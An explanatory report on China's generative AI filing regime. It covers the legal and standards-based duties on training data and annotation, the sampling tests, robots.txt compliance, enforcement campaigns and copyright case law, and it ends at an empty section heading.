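# Training data and annotation duties in China's generative AI filing

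## The legal duties, the standards and the filing

China requires companies to file many generative AI services with the government before the public can use them. Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio or video, such as the chatbots DeepSeek and Doubao. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the filing (备案) procedure. Its legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other government bodies issued these rules in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

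The Interim Measures cover a model's training data as well as its output. Article 7 governs the training data itself, the text, pictures and recordings from which a model learns. Article 8 governs annotation, the labels and example answers that developers add to that data. Both articles are short and general, but since 1 November 2025 three national standards have turned them into tests with pass marks: GB/T 45654-2025 on the safety of generative AI services (the Basic Requirements), GB/T 45652-2025 on pre-training and fine-tuning data (the Training Data Specification) and GB/T 45674-2025 on annotation (the Annotation Specification).

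Developers build large models from billions of web pages that no person has read through, so the usual objection to these duties is that nobody can vouch for the data. How far this objection holds depends a good deal on the exact wording of the law.

### Who must file, who may register and who is exempt

Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English text, requires a safety assessment and a filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Interim Measures don't define this phrase, which comes from older internet law. A 2018 regulation applies it to forums, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to act together. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from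 the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), the algorithm recommendation rules of March 2022 already used the phrase to decide who must file. A general chatbot open to everyone easily fits the phrase, but it is less clear whether a narrow tool does, such as one that drafts captions for product photographs.

Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and public cultural bodies from the Interim Measures if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, expected this exemption to lighten the burden during development and to reassure firms that use such tools internally. For training data, the exemption may be only temporary, because Article 7 covers pre-training. A laboratory that later opens its model to the public has to account for data it collected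 while exempt.

If a service only calls a model that someone else has already filed, its provider can follow a lighter procedure and register the service (登记) with the local CAC office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November 2026, requires that the service "directly" call the filed model, through an API (a programming interface) or by other means. The logic is that the first company's filing has already dealt with the training data. A company that trains the model further on its own material is in a different position, since Article 7 names "optimization training" as well as pre-training. The notice sets no threshold for how much further training makes a service ineligible for registration.

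### What Articles 7 and 8 require

Article 7 has five items, all addressed to the provider, meaning the organisation or person that offers the service.

1. The provider must use data and foundation models from lawful sources. A company that builds on another developer's model therefore answers for that choice as well as for its own data.
2. It must not infringe intellectual property rights that others lawfully hold. The item contains no exception for training.
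3. Where the data include personal information, it needs the consent of the people concerned or another ground found in laws and administrative regulations.
4. It must take effective measures to raise the quality of the data and to increase their truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.
5. It must comply with the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and other legislation, and with the "regulatory requirements of relevant departments in charge".

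The closing words of the fifth item are important because they give the regulator's own requirements a legal basis. Article 4 adds a duty to guard against discrimination by ethnicity, faith, sex, age and other traits when selecting training data.

Article 8 applies when developers annotate data. The provider must write clear, specific and workable annotation rules, assess the quality of the annotation and spot-check its accuracy. It must also train the annotators and supervise their work. AGORA's English text uses "manual tagging", but the Chinese term is just 数据标注 (data annotation), so the article's wording also covers machine-produced labels.

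### From a guarantee to "effective measures"

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a first draft on 11 April 2023. It adopted the final text on 23 May, according to the official Chinese version, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The draft required providers to ensure that their data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. As Duan and colleagues pointed out, the final Article 7 instead requires them to take effective measures to improve those qualities.

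Read literally, the draft would have put a provider in breach for a single false page. Under the final text, compliance depends on whether the provider had a method for improving data quality and whether it worked. A provider can sample and filter its data, discard the worst sources, keep records and still admit that errors remain. The objection about web-scale data is therefore much weaker on quality.

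The words "effective measures" appear only in the fourth item. The duties on lawful sources, intellectual property and personal information have no such qualifier, so under the text a provider that trained on a pirated library cannot use its good filters as a defence. The drafters softened the second item slightly. The draft required data free of infringing content, while the final text forbids the provider to infringe. This shifts the focus from the dataset's contents to the company's conduct, but the text does not specify how much checking is enough.

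Law firms welcomed the revision. Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, a side-by-side comparison of the two texts, judged the final duties more restrained and the text as a whole more encouraging to industry. Duan and colleagues agreed but warned that the rules on training data would still call for "creative solutions" combining technology and legal compliance. Both wrote within days of publication, before regulators had shown what they would accept as effective.

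### How the duties became tests

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released draft basic safety requirements for generative AI in October 2023, two months after the Interim Measures took effect. The draft turned general duties into measurable requirements, such as rejecting a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is found to be illegal or unhealthy. The committee issued the final version in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. TC260-003 instructed providers to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the report when they file.

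TC260-003 is a technical document, which ranks below a national standard. Of the three national standards of 2025, the Basic Requirements took over its role, and the other two went into more detail on training data and on annotation. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the draft Training Data Specification by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that "safety" in the draft includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or presents China in an unflattering light, as well as protecting people from physical harm and preventing disinformation. A dataset can therefore fail a safety test for reasons that developers elsewhere would not consider safety issues.

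None of the three standards is compulsory. Under China's Standardization Law, standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those marked GB/T are recommended, meaning the state encourages companies to adopt them. A provider does not break the law just by ignoring the Basic Requirements.

Applicants follow the standards, which are only recommended, because the filing makes them close to compulsory in practice. Article 17 requires a safety assessment but does not describe one. The Basic Requirements do, and an applicant who preferred another method would have to persuade the reviewer that it was as good. The official list of filing documents also includes a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Both come from the standards work and appear nowhere in the Interim Measures.

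### What an applicant submits, and who reviews it

The Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, distinguishes algorithm filing from model filing. Algorithm filing dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and a provider completes it online within ten working days after its service starts. Model filing, the procedure this report covers, comes before launch. Article 17 refers to the algorithm rules for its formalities, so in August 2023 *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) described the regime as algorithm filing plus a safety assessment. The separate model filing developed more from practice than from the article's wording.

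For model filing the Guangzhou guide asks for the following:

- general information on the company and product, the service's functions, how the algorithm works, the training data and the content review system
- a launch filing form
- a safety assessment report
- the service agreement and privacy policy
- the annotation rules
- the list of blocked keywords and the test questions
- details of the API, with test accounts of two kinds, one with the provider's added moderation switched on and one without it

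A company that only registers can leave out the safety assessment report.

The provider first notifies the provincial CAC office and obtains the form. It then carries out its own assessment, writes up the materials and submits them with the test accounts. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the provider revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. If both pass, the provincial office forwards the case to the national CAC, which repeats the document review, runs its own technical review and issues a filing number. A provider that fails at the national stage has to start the filing over. The guide describes the same process for registration, whereas the CAC's notice of November 2026 leaves registration to local offices.

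The guide gives no deadline for any of these steps. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing reported an average of two months in February 2026, after the city introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants. Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than any other place in the country. The two-month average probably reflects its office's unusual experience, and applicants elsewhere may wait longer.

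The training data entry in the general information, the safety assessment report and the annotation rules all contain evidence about training data, and the provider writes all three. The guide does not ask for a copy of the dataset, and it is hard to see what a provincial office would do with one for a large model. Reviewers can, however, examine the model directly. The account without added moderation is especially useful because it shows what the model produces without the outer filters, which may reveal a badly screened dataset. This evidence is indirect, because a model can decline every forbidden question and still have learned from pirated books or leaked personal records.

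### Inspections, penalties and campaigns

Article 19 lets the authorities inspect a service after launch. During an inspection, the provider must explain, on request, the source, scale and type of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithm works, and must give technical and data support. (AGORA's English text has "models" where the Chinese has 规模, scale.) Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. A provider that kept no record of where its data came from will find it hard to explain the source, which is a good reason to start keeping records before collection begins.

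The penalties in the Interim Measures are mild. Article 21 refers first to the penalties in other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities may warn the provider, criticize it publicly or order a correction, and they may suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) noted that the final text dropped the draft's fines and the power to terminate a service. Other laws still allow large fines. Under the PIPL, a serious breach involving personal information can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

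For most companies, the stronger sanction is being kept off the market. Providers must display the model name and the filing or registration number of the service they use, and Huawei now checks for filing when it reviews apps for its store. The CAC counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered ones by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. The first ten months of 2026 therefore brought 497 new filings, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

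Enforcement has come mainly through campaigns. On 30 April 2025, days after the three standards appeared, the CAC opened a three-month drive against the misuse of AI. *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse* (Wininger, 2025) lists "lax management of training corpus" among the drive's first targets. The CAC included in this category data that infringe intellectual property or privacy, data from illegal sources, false content crawled from the internet, and the failure to check and clean a dataset regularly. According to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), the first phase dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, though that total also included face-swapping and voice-cloning tools.

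A four-month campaign followed in April 2026, with unfiled models listed first among its targets. The notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, had a separate heading for training data problems: lax vetting, illegal or harmful content, doubtful sources, unauthorised use of other people's text, images, audio and video, and thin coverage with too little high-quality material. Another heading covered data poisoning, in which people plant false or malicious material for models to pick up. A third covered open-source communities' failure to properly review the datasets they host.

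The Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that in the first phase, regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and took down nine open-source datasets. It also reports that the Zhejiang office ordered corrections covering training data safety, and that DeepSeek built anomaly detection into its data collection to catch malicious samples. In September, the administration's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) added that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot were strictly vetting their raw training material. This is the regulator's own account, and it gives no figures for the vetting.

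Nine datasets is a small number compared with 14,000 products. The cases the CAC published in September all concerned what accounts and services showed users, and neither announcement named a provider punished for its training data. Regulators now inspect training data regularly, but the punishments they publicise are still for output, which anyone can see.

### What 2026 has added

Articles 7 and 8 of the Interim Measures still have their 2023 wording, and the CAC continues to run the filing under the Measures. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to building up training data resources and strengthening safety supervision, but it gives providers no new data duty.

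More specific rules apply to services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. The CAC and four other departments announced them on 10 April, and GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reported a ban on passing users' interaction data to third parties. The draft of December 2025 had a separate article on training data, with duties to keep sources traceable and to assess the safety of synthetic (model-generated) data. The measures took effect in July. That month, the national planning commission called for faster work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

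The most recent proposal could matter more for training data. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, which was not among the seven bodies behind the Interim Measures, opened a draft policy on data rules for AI to public comment. 高 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*, that the draft contains twelve measures. According to Yicai's *国家数据局征求意见 推动完善数据规则以赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026), it supports training on data that companies collect or generate, on derived data and on data obtained by agreement, and it encourages paying for data.

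One clause in the draft extends the idea behind "effective measures". According to Yicai's *国家数据局征求意见* (2026), a company that has followed the law and taken reasonable and necessary precautions could cite them to reduce or avoid liability. The clause covers privacy, trade secrets and copyright, for which Article 7 offers no such allowance. But it deals with what a model generates, so a provider sued for copying works into its training set could not safely rely on it, even if the draft were adopted unchanged.

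## Choosing, recording and screening data sources

A provider first decides where to get its training data. The main rules for this step are in the Basic Requirements, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from China's market regulator (SAMR) and its standards agency (SAC) that CSET has translated. The Training Data Specification, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), repeats most of these rules and adds a few that are harder to meet. Many of the tests in both standards consist of drawing a random sample and counting the failures.

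### The 5 percent test

Before collecting from a source, the provider samples its content at random. If more than 5 percent is illegal and unhealthy information, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection it samples again, and if the share is above 5 percent, it may not train on that source's data. A source can be, for example, a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. People can check the content, or software can check it using keywords or a classification model, which is a program trained to sort items into categories.

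According to Jiang's *China proposes stricter curbs on training data and models*, the October 2023 draft would have blacklisted failing sources. The 2025 standard has no blacklist and does not stop a provider from retesting a source after its owner has cleaned it up.

Illegal and unhealthy information means content showing any of 29 listed risks. Seventeen concern political and other prohibited content or discrimination. The other twelve are commercial violations and violations of people's rights, including copyright and privacy infringement and the use of algorithms for monopolistic behaviour. A checker can easily recognise a pornographic page, but an ordinary news article is harder to classify. The publisher owns the copyright and the article names people, so training on it without permission might infringe both copyright and personal information rights. If that made the article "illegal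 and unhealthy", most websites would fail, and the standard's rules on crawled pages would apply to almost nothing. The standard doesn't specify how to treat such articles, but it makes more sense to count only pages that are themselves infringing, such as a pirated novel or a leaked list of phone numbers.

It also doesn't set a sample size for the source test. The assessor draws at least 10 percent of the provider's test records and checks the share of bad content in each and what the provider did about sources over the limit. A provider that checked 20 pages per site would pass a site with 10 percent bad content about 39 percent of the time. With 100 pages, the chance falls to about 6 percent. In a crawl of a million domains, that would mean checking 100 million pages, which only software can do.

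### Records for each kind of source

The two standards together ask for the following records.

| Kind of data | What the provider keeps | What the assessor samples |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source datasets | Name of dataset and organisation; proof of compliance with the licence, or a separate authorisation | At least 10 percent of the datasets |
| Self-collected data, including crawled pages | Collection log with time and source; the URL for web pages | At least 1,000 items |
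| Bought data | Binding contract; the supplier's commitments on source, quality and safety, with evidence; a record of the provider's own review | At least 10 percent of the transactions |
| User input | Record of the user's authorisation; name of the service and an identifier for the user | At least 10 percent of the data or 1,000 items |

If a supplier can't give the commitments and the evidence, the provider must not use the data. Some open datasets contain only links, for example to images on other people's websites. A provider has to treat anything it downloads from those links as self-collected, so the dataset's licence is not enough.

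The 2024 draft of the Training Data Specification, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), required source metadata on every data sample. The final text is softer, listing what the metadata must contain "when" a provider adds them. But the test is stricter, as the assessor now looks for the metadata in at least 1,000 items from each type of source, up from 100 in the draft.

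Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the traceability rules are difficult to enforce (*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft of the Basic Requirements). For web pages, though, the source is easy to record, because a crawler can log each address it visits and the time. Every passage in FineWeb-Edu, a large English dataset of educational web text, comes with its exact URL and collection date (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*).

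Enforcement is also difficult because a sample drawn from the logged data can't reveal anything the provider left out of the log. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, whom Bit Wise cites, argued that a company could train on forbidden data and conceal it. Bit Wise also reports that almost no developers hire an outside assessor, although the standard allows it.

### Pages closed to crawlers

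Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch but doesn't block them from fetching others. The Basic Requirements forbid providers to collect data that others have expressly declared off limits, including data restricted by robots.txt or other technical means and personal information that someone has refused to provide. Chinese courts widely accept the robots.txt protocol as part of the industry's business ethics. The Han Kun lawyers 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026) also warn in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that mass scraping of a public platform without permission may count as unfair competition if it replaces the platform's service or free-rides on its data.

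To test this, the assessor randomly draws 100 of the 1,000 self-collected items already sampled for their logs. None may contain barred data. (The Chinese original of SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) draws the 100 from the same 1,000, although CSET's translation suggests they are additional items.) If 1 percent of a provider's self-collected items contain barred data, it passes about 37 percent of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. At 0.1 percent, it passes about 90 percent of the time.

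A crawler that ignored robots.txt altogether would collect far more than 1 percent barred items. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined 11.56 million image-text samples from the top 50 domains in an English-language collection. For 2.62 million of them, or 23 percent, the site completely barred Bytespider, the crawler of Doubao's owner ByteDance. A provider with that share of barred items would have almost no chance of passing. The test can therefore reliably catch a crawler that disregards the files, but not one that makes occasional mistakes.

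Robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers have grown quickly. According to *terms.txt* (2026), in April 2023 they covered almost none of the tokens (word fragments) in the web corpora it discusses. By April 2024 they covered more than 5 percent of all tokens and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained domains. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of the world's million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training datasets. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2 percent blocked OpenAI's crawler. These figures are worldwide, and the share among Chinese sites may differ.

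Obeying robots.txt files is easy to automate, so a rule with no allowance for failure is less harsh than it looks. Old data are harder to defend. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20 percent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 come from domains that now block Common Crawl from those same pages. The Basic Requirements forbid collecting barred data, which suggests that compliance should be judged by the file in force on the day of the crawl, but an assessor looking at the website today will see only the current file. A provider would be wise to save each site's robots.txt along with the pages, although the standard calls only for timestamps and source information.

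A website can also forbid scraping in its terms of service, which a crawler can't reliably interpret. *terms.txt* reports that such terms restrict 45 percent of C4, another web dataset, and that they often contradict the same site's robots.txt. The standard's examples of express refusal aren't exhaustive, so a written prohibition might also count. If it does, a provider can't meet this duty just by making its crawler obey robots.txt.

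The 100-item test covers only self-collected data. A provider that downloads a dataset made from Common Crawl has to show that it follows the dataset's licence, but the assessor doesn't check the underlying pages against robots.txt. Ready-made web datasets therefore pass this part of the assessment more easily than a provider's own crawl, even when the text is the same.

Complying with crawler blocks may also lower the quality of the data that providers can still collect. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of 3,668 news outlets, 55.4 percent of those rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, against 3.7 percent of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar gap between reputable and misinformation sites. Under Article 7, providers should make their data more truthful and accurate, but a crawler that obeys these blocks will collect relatively more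 from less reliable outlets. The damage so far seems limited, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti saw no decline in the educational quality of web text. Providers can also buy licences from the newspapers.

### Foreign and model-generated data

Data in each language and of each type must come from several sources. A provider that uses foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion, and the Training Data Specification applies this requirement to each batch of training. "Foreign" means from outside mainland China, so it includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Neither standard gives a ratio, so the provider has to choose one and be ready to explain it to the assessor, who checks the usage records and judges whether the mix is reasonable.

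TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the forerunner of the Basic Requirements, banned training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity rules. Both 2025 standards omit that clause, so under them text from a blocked foreign website has to pass the same content tests as any other text, though the laws behind the blocking still apply.

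Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. The Training Data Specification covers such data only in its chapter on fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular fields or tasks. The provider must record which company's service produced the data, the version, the date and an identifier for the data. It must also have a procedure for finding and dealing with hallucinations, which are false statements that the first model generated and the second might learn as fact. The Basic Requirements count data that a provider produces itself as self-collected, so a company that generates its own pre-training text still needs a log, but no one has to check that text specifically for hallucinations.

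### Filtering and the final checks

The provider must then filter all its training data, including data from sources that passed the 5 percent test. It can use keywords, classification models, manual spot checks or other methods. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and needs updating at least weekly, but it only has to cover the 17 risks in the first two groups. Classifiers should cover all 31 listed risks, including two that apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

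The Training Data Specification also requires providers to assess each language and build tools for it, such as keyword lists and classifiers. This is a large task for the biggest developers. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Good tools exist for Chinese and English, but a provider may struggle to find people who can write a list of politically sensitive terms in a language with few speakers in China.

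After filtering, the assessor checks each modality (text, images, audio or video) both manually and with software. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 percent must qualify. Software examines at least 10 percent of the total volume, of which at least 98 percent must qualify.

The manual check allows at most 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. A corpus in which 3 percent of items are bad will almost always pass, because the sample would contain 120 bad items on average and rarely more than 160. A corpus with 4 percent passes about half the time, and one with 5 percent about 0.2 percent of the time. A provider could therefore choose only sources just under the 5 percent limit, pass every source test and still almost certainly fail the manual check. To bring such a corpus down to 3 percent, the filter has to remove about two fifths of the bad items.

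These odds depend on the size of the sample and barely on the size of the corpus, which is why 4,000 items can be enough. If an average item has 1,000 tokens, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens make 36 billion items, and the manual check covers one in nine million. It still measures the share of bad content to within about 0.6 percentage points, but it is unlikely to find rare content. If someone planted a thousand poisoned pages in that corpus, the chance that the sample would include even one is about one in nine thousand. The Training Data Specification recommends a separate check for poisoned data, and its assessment clause makes that check optional.

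On the same assumption, the software check would cover 3.6 billion items, or 3.6 trillion tokens. The provider has already filtered the entire corpus, so checking a tenth of it again adds relatively little work. The weakness of this check is that the standard doesn't stop a provider from testing with the same classifier it used for filtering. The classifier would miss the same items again, and the corpus would score close to 100 percent. The manual check is more informative, provided that the checkers are honest and the provider doesn't draw a new sample after each failure. With two attempts, a corpus with 4 percent bad content would have about a three in four chance of passing.

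The Training Data Specification also contains a much stricter test than either. The assessor draws at least 1,000 items from the pre-processed data, and the corpus fails if even one illegal or unhealthy item among them has not already been recorded and excluded from training. A corpus with 0.1 percent of such items would pass only 37 percent of the time. One with 3 percent would pass the 4,000-item check but have essentially no chance of passing this one. The standard doesn't explain why one clause allows 4 percent and another allows none. The Basic Requirements contain only the more lenient test.

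### How well the rules fit data from the whole web

Chinese companies have complained about controls on training data. Bit Wise quotes an April 2024 article in which Alibaba asked regulators to avoid excessive control of training data and rely more on restricting model outputs. Alibaba wanted to keep firm limits on the data only to protect national security, personal information and trade secrets.

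The quality of Chinese web text lends some support to this complaint. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group, looked for signs of polluted training data in the vocabularies of language models. A model's vocabulary contains strings of characters that were common in the text used to build it. In the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models, more than 40 percent of the Chinese entries longer than two characters referred to pornography or online gambling. The researchers also estimated that pages related to a single adult performer made up around 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's training data. If all those pages were bad, they would account for an eighth of the 4 percent that the manual check allows.

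GPT had the worst vocabulary of the 24 models tested, so a Chinese provider with better filters may start from cleaner text. Pornography and gambling spam are also relatively easy for a classifier to recognise. The evidence shows that filtering Chinese web text is necessary and probably expensive, but gives little reason to think a provider can't get below 4 percent.

A provider can also start with data that someone else has cleaned. The state encourages this. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reports that six state-linked institutes published guidelines for building high-quality datasets in August 2025 under the guidance of the National Data Administration. One example is CCI 2.0, a Chinese web corpus that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence compiled with domestic legal requirements in mind. It holds about half a terabyte of text, which is less than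 1 percent of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. A company that fine-tunes a model or trains a small one can use such corpora instead of doing much of the screening itself. A company training a leading general model will still have to crawl the web or buy data from someone who does.

Most of the content rules are manageable at this scale because they require filters and samples and allow some error. The diversity rule is the hardest to reconcile with web data. According to the Training Data Specification, each source must supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type, such as images, code or text in one language. If a source is a domain name, as in the Basic Requirements, no type could have more than 100 sources. A normal web crawl would fail because it has millions of sources, nearly all of them far below 1 percent.

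The assessment clause in the same standard supports a looser reading. It calls for two or more sources per type, such as websites, other organisations or individuals, and service users. It then applies the 1 percent minimum to each "kind" of source (每种) rather than each individual one. On this reading, a provider could take 90 percent of its Chinese text from websites, 8 percent from suppliers and 2 percent from users. The clause is badly drafted, since it appears under a heading about open-source datasets, but its result is workable. The 2024 draft called only for multiple sources. The drafters may have added the minimum to stop providers from claiming diversity by adding a tiny second source.

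Even under the looser reading, a provider whose users supplied 0.5 percent of its Chinese text would have to find more user text or leave it out, although neither choice would make the data safer. The main requirement still refers to "each" source (每个), and a strict reviewer could insist on that wording. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, which sells compliance services, told developers that provincial offices often expect better results than the standards require. A provider that relies on web data should therefore state in its assessment report that it counts sources by kind, and cite the assessment clause as its reason.

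## Copyright and personal information in training data

Most web pages that pass the content filters are still under copyright, and many name real people. Article 7 does not excuse providers that try but fail to meet its copyright and personal information requirements. For copyright, the standards mostly require paperwork, but for personal information they require a sampling test with no failures allowed.

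### What an assessor checks on copyright

The Basic Requirements give a provider four duties on intellectual property:

- have a policy and rules for the training data, and name a person in charge
- respect the rights that others lawfully hold
- open a complaints channel, and update the policy as national policy changes and complaints come in
- warn users in the service agreement about the risks of using generated content, and agree with them who is responsible for what

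The assessor reads the policy and interviews the person in charge, who has to show an understanding of the subject. The assessor then looks for a technical plan against infringement and enters test questions into the service. The assessor also checks the complaints channel, the log of policy updates and the user agreement, but none of these steps involves opening the training data.

The Training Data Specification bars a provider from training on data that it finds, before training, to be infringing. The assessor samples at least 1,000 pre-processed items and looks for records of the main infringement risks and how the provider handled them. The ban covers only infringement the provider finds, but a provider with no records of looking for it would have trouble with this check.

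One clause calls for providers to filter out images "involving" intellectual property, which would remove almost every photograph on the web. This is probably a drafting error, because the matching clauses for audio and video and the assessment clause for images use "infringing" instead.

Whether an ordinary news article or drawing infringes when a provider trains on it without a licence depends on copyright law, which is unsettled.

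### Whether unlicensed training infringes

A company that crawls a novel and stores it for training makes a copy, and the Copyright Law generally reserves copying to the copyright owner. Article 24 lists the uses that need neither permission nor payment, such as private study and making a few copies for teaching or scientific research. Training a commercial model fits none of them well. The last item allows other uses provided for in laws and administrative regulations, but none of these yet mentions training. The Interim Measures couldn't add an exception for training, because they rank below administrative regulations.

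The lawyers 蔡 and 邱 (2026), in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, apply the three-step test that Article 24 has contained in full since 2020. The use must be one of the special cases in the law, must not interfere with the normal use of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner. They conclude that unlicensed training fails the first step, so its effect on the owner is irrelevant. If the provider got the work from an illegal source, they see infringement without needing the test.

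Courts may have a more flexible route. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court issued a policy document for special cases where innovation or commercial development truly requires the use of a work. It lets judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market, much as American courts do. 蔡 and 邱 report that some scholars think the document imported the American approach, while others think it only helps judges interpret the first step.

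Other scholars want a new copyright exception for training. A draft AI law by academics at China University of Political Science and Law would allow training on copyrighted data if the purpose differs from the data's original one and the training neither affects the data's normal use nor unreasonably harms the copyright owner. The draft has no legal effect, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the legislature has not published an official draft of an AI law.

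### The court cases

The first ruling came from the Guangzhou Internet Court on 8 February 2024. A website had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, when users asked for them. The court found that the site had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation, awarded 10,000 yuan and ordered measures such as keyword filters. The court didn't rule on training because a third party provided the drawing function (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026, in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*).

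On 25 September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a platform whose users had uploaded Ultraman pictures to train LoRA models, small add-ons that teach an image generator a particular character or style. The court ordered the platform to pay 30,000 yuan for contributory infringement, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, but refused the copyright owner's request to make it delete all material and data related to Ultraman. It reasoned that training generally analyses earlier works for their style and structure, keeps them only temporarily and doesn't show them to the public. Training could therefore count as fair use unless there was evidence that it aimed to use the work's original expression, affected normal use of the work or unreasonably harmed the owner.

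This is the most helpful ruling for providers, but it is a weak precedent. The remarks concern the remedy, and the court didn't tie them to any use listed in Article 24. The intermediate court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024 without reviewing this point because the owner had appealed only on other claims.

A Shanghai case concerned Medusa, a character from the series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user named Li had trained and sold two LoRA models, using more than twenty screenshots as training data. In November 2025, the district court held that Li had copied the character while extracting the pictures and throughout the training, publication and use of the models, according to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. On 29 April 2026, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the ruling against Li and cleared the platform, according to MLex's *Chinese court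 upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026).

However, the appeal court changed the reasoning. According to 蔡 and 邱, it held that putting pictures into a LoRA model infringes the reproduction right only once the model generates something substantially similar to the original. The model keeps a statistical compression of the pictures and may not be able to reproduce them.

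If other courts follow this view, providers will face much less legal risk from training, but the view may not protect the dataset itself. The same court defined copying as fixing a work in a new copy that can reproduce it directly or indirectly. A folder of crawled novels on a company's server seems to meet that definition, regardless of what the model later retains.

The suit with facts closest to a developer's own data collection is still open, as far as public reports show. Four illustrators sued the operator of Xiaohongshu, a social media platform, claiming that its image generator, Trik AI, was trained on their work without permission. The Beijing Internet Court heard the case in June 2024. In September 2026, People's Court Daily's *以“首善担当”回应“国之大者”* (2026) reviewed that court's landmark AI judgments and didn't mention the suit. Two months later, 蔡 and 邱 wrote that existing cases didn't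 show how courts would treat a developer that pre-trains on lawfully obtained works and whose output resembles none of them.

The Supreme People's Court did not set a rule on unlicensed training in its 24-article Opinions on AI disputes of 7 September 2026. Judge Li Jian told reporters that views on the issue differed too widely for one, according to *最高法发布重要《意见》* (孟, 2026).

*最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) summarises the drafters' commentary on whether training is fair use. Supporters compare training to human learning and argue that it usually reproduces nothing and that asking every owner for permission would cost far too much. Opponents reply that models sometimes do reproduce works or compete with them, that training varies too much for a single rule, and that the law's exceptions don't cover it. The last objection is hard to answer on the present text of Article 24. The high cost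 of licences is a good reason to create an exception, but it doesn't show that one already exists.

Under the Opinions, a copyright owner who sues a developer over its AI's output must first show that the AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then give evidence of its data sources, its training process and how the model works. The collection logs a provider keeps for its filing would therefore also help it in court, unless they show that it copied the work.

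### Consent and public information

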